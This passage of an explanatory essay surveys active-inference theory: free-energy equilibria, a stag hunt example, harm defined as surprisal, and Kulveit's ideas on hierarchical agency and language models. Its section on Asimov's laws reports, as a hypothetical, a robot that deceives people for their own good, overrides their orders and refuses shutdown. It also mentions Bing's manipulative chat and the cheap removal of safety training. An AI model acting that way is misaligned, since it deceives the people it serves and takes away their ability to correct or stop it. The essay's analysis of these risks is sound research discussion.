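The larger limitation is that the theorems cover agents that choose badly but include no specific results about agents with incorrect beliefs. *Free-Energy Equilibria* offers a framework for agents with biased or incorrect world models, and its definitions allow for them. But to connect the new equilibria to the old ones, Hyland assumes that every agent knows the rules of the game, everyone's utilities and the other agents' policies. The agents' beliefs also stay fixed throughout.

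### A stag hunt

The stag hunt shows what the one-move formula implies for cooperation. This example of noisy, or quantal, response does not come from either joint paper. Two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare always gets 3. If the players are perfectly rational, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. The table gives the equilibria in which both players hunt stag with the same probability.

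| Rationality parameter | Default chance of stag | Chance of stag in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | Almost 0%, 83% or 99% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% |

With an even default, cooperation is a possible equilibrium at $\beta=5$ but not at $\beta=1$. It becomes possible at about 3.6. Below that, it unravels. A player with $\beta=1$ who is certain that the other will hunt stag will still hunt stag only 73% of the time. The other player's best reply to 73% is 48%, the reply to that is 25%, and so on down to 6%. Neither player has become greedier. Each is a little unreliable, and hunting stag is worthwhile only with a reliable partner. (The 83% equilibrium is unstable, since a small change in either direction leads away from it.)

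The last row shows that players with the same low rationality parameter hunt stag 95% of the time if that was already their default habit. A policymaker who wanted more cooperation from such players could therefore try to change their habits instead of making them more rational.

### What is best for the group

*Free-Energy Equilibria* also proposes studying cooperation by contrasting its equilibria with joint free-energy minimisation, in which the agents' policies minimise free energy for the group as a whole. In the stag hunt with $\beta=1$ and an even default, if the joint free energy is taken to be the sum of the two players' own, the joint minimum has both players hunting stag 99% of the time. Each is left with 3.31 after the penalty for departing from the default, so the penalty alone does not prevent cooperation. In the only equilibrium, the players fail to cooperate and each is left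 with 2.37, because neither counts the benefit that their own reliability brings to the other.

Simulations of active-inference agents show a similar conflict. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) gave each agent separate beliefs about the internal states of the others, and had two or three agents play repeated games. For games with more than one equilibrium, such as the stag hunt, they used the expected free energy of the whole group to map which starting conditions led to which equilibrium. They found that the agents do not necessarily minimise this total, even though each plans by minimising its own expected free energy. The agents use expected free energy and not the PDO, so the simulations do not test free-energy equilibria directly, but they are evidence against the idea that a group of free-energy minimisers will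 automatically behave like one larger minimiser.

Work published in 2026 under the name "game-theoretic free energy principle" starts from the group. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* assigns an energy to each possible coalition based on its members' synergy, which is what they achieve together beyond what smaller groups of them could achieve. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each by hunting hare and 8 in total by hunting stag together, so the synergy of the pair is 2. The paper defines a collective free energy over probability distributions of coalitions. Proponents of the principle have also proved that, for boundedly rational agents with only local information, stationary points of collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. This approach is better suited to studying which groups will form, whereas *Free-Energy Equilibria*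 models how a given set of players will behave.

### Can active inference handle conflicting goals?

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that active inference has no good way to model strategic interactions between different goals. A well-developed theory describes how utility maximisers compete and bargain, but Ngo saw no equivalent for active-inference agents. Hyland largely agrees. The thesis describes many simulations of active-inference agents that communicate, compete or coordinate, but Hyland writes that the field lacks a general theory of such interactions and offers free-energy equilibria as a step towards one.

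The joint models are an advance because they give a precise meaning to stable behaviour among agents that minimise free energy and have different preferences. However, Hyland proves the main results only for preferences built from utility functions. The agents in those theorems closely resemble the utility maximisers whose interactions game theory could already describe, except that they incur a penalty for leaving their defaults. The theorems also assume that the agents already know one another's policies, so they leave out much of what makes an interaction strategic, such as bluffing or working out what a rival wants. Hyland names learning about other players as a natural next step. The model also does not cover bargaining, and it gives each agent a single preference distribution, so it cannot yet describe competing goals within one agent.

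## What the work offers to AI alignment and agent foundations

The theorems in the joint models assume that agents' preferences are already specified. A machine that serves people has to learn what they want, and Da Costa and colleagues discuss how it might do so in the last part of their roadmap. In active inference, a person's world model contains their preferences, so a machine that learned the model could act to satisfy those preferences. Da Costa and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking about alignment, not as a finished solution.

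### Harm in nats

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as $\ln P(d)$, the log evidence for the person's world model, where $d$ is the data the person has at the time. Harm is $-\ln P(d)$, the surprise from the free-energy formula. An AI system is aligned with someone if its behaviour is probable under that person's model. An assistant that finishes a task the way its user intended scores well, and one that does something bizarre scores badly. They point out that a stone lying still also scores well, though it helps nobody. They support the definition with simulations in which it reproduces known behaviour of biological groups under harm, but they call this support post hoc.

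Suppose someone's friends throw a surprise party. If the person's model gave the party a probability of 0.01 and a quiet evening at home 0.5, the party has a surprisal of 4.61 nats and the quiet evening 0.69. If harm is measured by surprisal, the party did them more than six times as much harm as the quiet evening would have, however much they enjoyed it.

The reply is that the model represents how things should go from the person's point of view, rather than a forecast. Someone who loves parties can give them a high probability in this sense without expecting one tonight. This keeps the definition workable but makes the machine's task much harder, because it must separate what people want from what they expect, and behaviour reflects both. A person who carries an umbrella every day expects rain but doesn't want it. Someone who never applies for a better job may be content or may have given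 up hope of finding one.

The roadmap does not clearly separate expectations from preferences. Da Costa and colleagues summarise their approach as "expectations are preferences" and say that an agent can learn its preferences from data. If a machine infers someone's model from what usually happens to them, a person who has been mistreated for years will seem to suffer little harm from it.

In the podcast interview with Filan, Kulveit described the usual way of keeping wishes and forecasts apart. Evolution fixes a few beliefs that evidence cannot revise, which the field calls "fixed priors", a term Kulveit thinks is unfortunate. One is the belief that one's body is at a healthy temperature. A person who gets cold can't update this belief, so they have to warm up. Over a lifetime the brain learns further beliefs that serve the fixed ones, such as "I wear a jacket outdoors", and these work as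 goals. Kulveit also expects brains built this way to do some wishful thinking by default, so that someone hoping to meet a friend will see the friend's face in strangers. If he is right, a person's wishes and forecasts are partly mixed, and no observer could separate them cleanly.

Designers can avoid the problem on the machine's side by storing its beliefs and preferences separately. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes an agent built around a language model that writes both down in ordinary English, where people can read and edit them. Wen outlines experiments on abstract puzzles but reports no results. The proposal would make the machine's stated preferences easier to inspect, but it wouldn't help the machine work out anyone else's preferences.

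The definition also needs a rule for which data count, because total harm grows with the length of the record even when nothing goes wrong. For example, ten independent events with a probability of 0.5 each add up to 6.93 nats. Da Costa and colleagues say only that $d$ is some part of the person's past and present states.

### From empathy to Asimov's laws

Da Costa and colleagues call an agent empathetic if it represents other agents' mental states as well as the objects around it. To learn a person's world model, the agent assumes that the person acts to minimise expected free energy (or pursues some other objective), then infers that model from what the person sees and does. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do this on a small scale when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. The task is much easier if the agent can assume that the person's model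 is the same as its own, but an AI teacher, for example, could not assume this about a pupil.

An agent that minimises expected free energy has a reason to ask people questions, since the answers reduce ambiguity. But it could use what it learns to manipulate them, so the designer also has to give it preferences about their well-being.

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. To write a version of it, Da Costa and colleagues remove everything from the robot's expected free energy except one person's harm, $H$. Leaving out the past data again, this gives:

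$$G(a)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(P(H\mid a)\,\|\,P(H)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(H\mid a)}\big[-\ln P(o\mid H)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The designer chooses the preferred distribution $P(H)$ so that low harm is much more probable than high harm, for instance by making the probability fall exponentially as harm rises. The robot still has to model many other things to predict harm to the person, but only that harm and the robot's uncertainty about it affect what the robot does.

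Da Costa and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as cautious, but whether it is depends on how sharp the preferences are, as with the agent that accepted cold one time in ten. Suppose a robot is choosing between two equally ambiguous plans, one with a 1% chance of harm and one with none. If the designer gives "unharmed" a preferred probability of 0.99 and "harmed" 0.01, the dangerous plan has a risk of zero and the safe plan has a risk of 0.01 nats, so the robot picks the dangerous one. If the designer lowers the preferred probability of harm to one in ten thousand, the risks become 0.036 nats for the dangerous plan and 0.0001 for the safe one, and the robot picks the safe plan.

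The Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless that breaks the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn both. They put the other external states back into the formula with flat preferences, so that the robot doesn't care about them at first, and let experience shape those preferences. When a robot ignores people's orders, they experience something improbable under their models, which counts as harm, so the robot learns to obey. A destroyed robot can't prevent harm, so it also learns to protect itself.

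Nobody has simulated this. Da Costa and colleagues warn that the robot might deceive people for their own good. It would also do what it judged best for them even against their explicit orders, so the researchers suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well. Ordering it to switch itself off would be an obvious test, since it would have a reason to refuse if it thought people were safer with it running.

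The robot also plans only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it might not protect a heavy smoker who never thinks past next month. Da Costa and colleagues expect this problem to ease when the robot serves several people, because it will then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them. That seems optimistic, because another person's foresight does not add the smoker's distant illness to the model the robot uses to measure harm to the smoker.

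Serving several people also requires a joint preference distribution over everyone's harm. The simplest choice gives each person the same preferred distribution and treats them independently, but Da Costa and colleagues leave the choice open as an ethical and social question. Weighting everyone's harm equally in nats could still favour more demanding people. If one diner's model gives an ordinary meal a probability of 0.01 and another's gives it 0.5, the meal counts as 4.61 nats of harm to the first diner and 0.69 to the second.

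### What has been built so far

Da Costa and colleagues say that agents able to represent others whose models differ from their own do not yet exist. They cite a game-playing system from VERSES as evidence that other parts of the roadmap are practical. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) tested this system on ten simple games made for the purpose. AXIOM, which uses no neural network, divides the screen into objects and learns a small set of motions, such as falling and bouncing, and what happens when objects meet. It adds a component to its model when the existing ones explain a new event badly, and it regularly merges redundant components.

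Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game. AXIOM had a higher average score than two strong deep-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, in six of the ten games. It scored 206 in Hunt, where the other two scored 4 and 6, and 190 in Gold, where they scored −26 and −21. Its leads in Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. It tied with the better of the other two systems in two games and had the lowest average in Cross and Drive. Its model had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

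These results support the claim that an agent can learn the structure of a simple world quickly if it starts with the right assumptions about objects. Heins and colleagues built those assumptions in by hand and leave learning them from data to future work. The results give less support to the curiosity in active inference, because AXIOM's average score was higher in eight of the ten games without the term that rewards information, though many of the differences were small. The experiments have no bearing on alignment, because AXIOM got its preferences from the game's score and never had to work out what anyone else wanted.

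### Alignment without mind-reading

Da Costa and colleagues introduce a second route to alignment, in which agents reach a free-energy equilibrium without modelling one another's minds. Their example is the bacteria in a person's gut, which mostly serve their host well, presumably without knowing what it wants. Designers could try to build agents that move the whole group towards such an equilibrium. This approach might suit very large groups, or groups whose members differ widely in intelligence.

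The roadmap describes the equilibrium as the regime in which interactions maximise the well-being of every member. But the definition in the joint work rules out only gains that an agent could make on its own, so the stag hunt could leave both players worse off than necessary. In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), including Hyland, warn that a group can have many free-energy equilibria and that in some of them a few agents control the rest. A designer would therefore have to choose among equilibria, which again raises the question of whose preferences count.

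Da Costa and colleagues also cite simulations in which populations converge, possibly over evolutionary time, on an equilibrium where everyone has the same world model and preferences. Alignment is easier when agents already want the same things, and Da Costa and colleagues write in the roadmap that researchers need to extend the simulations to agents that learn their own preferences.

### Agents made of agents

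Kulveit's interest in active inference comes from a different problem. He told Filan that the chances of aligning AI would be better with something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than with a collection of heuristics and experience. He thinks existing theories lack an account of hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up, such as a company and its employees or a person and their conflicting desires.

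Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Kulveit uses a cult as an example of what it leaves out. The members have given up much of their independence to the group, but they say they approve when asked. Their utility functions now agree with the cult's, so the usual mathematics shows no conflict.

Kulveit went through the alternatives with Filan and found each incomplete. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, covers only the upward direction, from members to group, and typically produces something like a contract rather than another agent. Cartesian frames, a way of dividing the world into agent and environment that Scott Garrabrant and others developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contain no goals, so they can't express "the company wants its employees to be more loyal". In markets, the whole and its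 traders influence each other, but buying and selling is a narrow form of interaction, and poorer or slower traders can lose all their influence.

Kulveit sees the same gap in practical alignment problems. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit noted that Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and that the journalist presumably wanted a good story, which he got, though most people took the exchange as a plain failure. When the people behind a system want conflicting things and nobody has specified how to settle the conflict, almost any behaviour is aligned with some goal.

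Kulveit also worries that companies and states, which treat people fairly well partly because they need human minds to run, will need them less as they move their thinking to AI. He compared this to countries that live off oil and depend less on their citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic, and Kulveit answered that such countries may have had good institutions first. Kulveit discusses this worry in his 2025 position paper on gradual disempowerment.

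Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 post written as a conversation with the language model Claude, explains why he turned to active inference. Active inference expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs, so a company and an employee could be the same kind of mathematical object. A company could also have beliefs about its employees that act as goals. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control run both up and down the brain's hierarchy, a pattern he also wants for organisations. He told Filan that the group did not yet have the formalism. Few people are working on it, and Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that five to ten full-time researchers work on the whole agenda under which it lists Kulveit's post.

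### The case for utility functions

Most earlier work on agent foundations describes agents as maximising expected utility. In this theory, anything whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. The theory doesn't define where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, so an economist chooses to treat a household or a firm as an agent. Active inference starts from the boundary, but a boundary isn't enough to identify an agent, since a stone has one too. Kulveit's own test, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, relies on neither theory. He calls something an agent if describing it by its goals is short and useful, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse". The test works equally well with utility functions and free energy.

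Utility theory gives a clearer account of what agents want because it keeps wants and beliefs apart. In it, the surprise party can be both improbable and good without further explanation. Filan pressed Kulveit on a related point. If someone predicts that they will see their hand holding a cup, they could make the prediction come true by looking at a picture of exactly that, without getting any tea. Kulveit replied that a good world model would rarely be fooled by a still picture, and that the difference between perceiving and acting lies at the edge of the body, in how muscles differ from the cells of the eye. He conceded that a convincing fake does work. In experiments, people come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs when someone strokes it in time with their hidden real hand. This problem is more serious for machines than for people, because an AI system that can alter its own inputs could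 make convincing fakes for itself. A utility function over the state of the world at least assigns no value to the picture, although the agent still has to work out what is real.

In practice the two theories can make the same predictions. Kuhn found a match between active inference and utility maximisers with limited deliberation, which is exact when the agent can see the whole state of the world and slightly off when part of it is hidden.

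Utility theory also covers more of how agents combine than Kulveit's examples suggest. Several utility maximisers can agree to act as a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The group is then the same type of object as its members, as Kulveit asks, and its utility function can include how loyal they are. The results can look harsh, though. If two such agents value cake in proportion to how much they get, the group may give all of it to whichever takes fewer resources to supply. Defenders reply that when the agents made the agreement, each could expect more cake on average.

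A reader of Kulveit's post suggested another approach, based on utilities, and called it extremely simplistic. In this approach, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide between heads and tails. Each may have intent, since tossing is the best choice for someone who believes the other will outguess any fixed call. The pair has no intent, because a random mixture of outcomes is never better than the best outcome in it. If both people make fixed choices, the pair can have intent too.

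None of this deals with the cult. Saying that its members have lost something requires a standard for how preferences may fairly change, but utility theory normally takes preferences as given. Active inference lets beliefs and preferences change through the same kind of learning, so it is a reasonable place to look for such a standard, though it doesn't contain one yet.

### Language models as unusual agents

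Kulveit has also applied active inference to existing AI systems. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that a language model fits the theory except that it barely perceives the results of its own actions. They treat training as perception, since the model learns to predict text, and its outputs as actions, because people publish them, follow the plans in them and feed them into other software. But developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, so models learned little from the results of their actions.

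This view gives a simple explanation of why language models make things up. Kulveit and colleagues compare a model in training to a person overhearing conversations whose speakers and year change every few minutes. If that person hears about a woman drawing her sword, they can't tell whether the speaker is describing history, a fantasy novel or a video game. All three would seem equally real to a listener with no other contact with the world.

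Kulveit and colleagues predicted that the loop would close as developers trained models on their predecessors' outputs, on conversations with users, or continuously. This would make the models more self-aware. Someone watching the building they are in through hundreds of security cameras could find themselves on the screens most easily by waving a hand. Likewise, a model that sees the effects of its actions can work out which part of the world it is. The models would also start to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more agentic.

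Filan objected that a chatbot already closes the loop, since every word it produces becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit agreed that this happens within a conversation, but said that it doesn't feed back into training, where most of a model's learning happens. He also granted that a model trained only to predict text has nothing like the fixed beliefs that drive people. Later training is meant to add some, such as beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, but Kulveit thinks they are shallower than a person's, because a person's world model develops around such beliefs from birth. Filan mentioned that one can remove a large model's safety training for under a hundred dollars.

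Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to build language models that act and see the results, for commercial reasons, and developers have since done so. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the developers set out to make agents and trained the models on rewards. Testing the more worrying prediction would require letting a model trained only to predict act and see the results, then checking whether it began to steer what it reads. ML Anthology lists no later paper by Kulveit that describes such a test.
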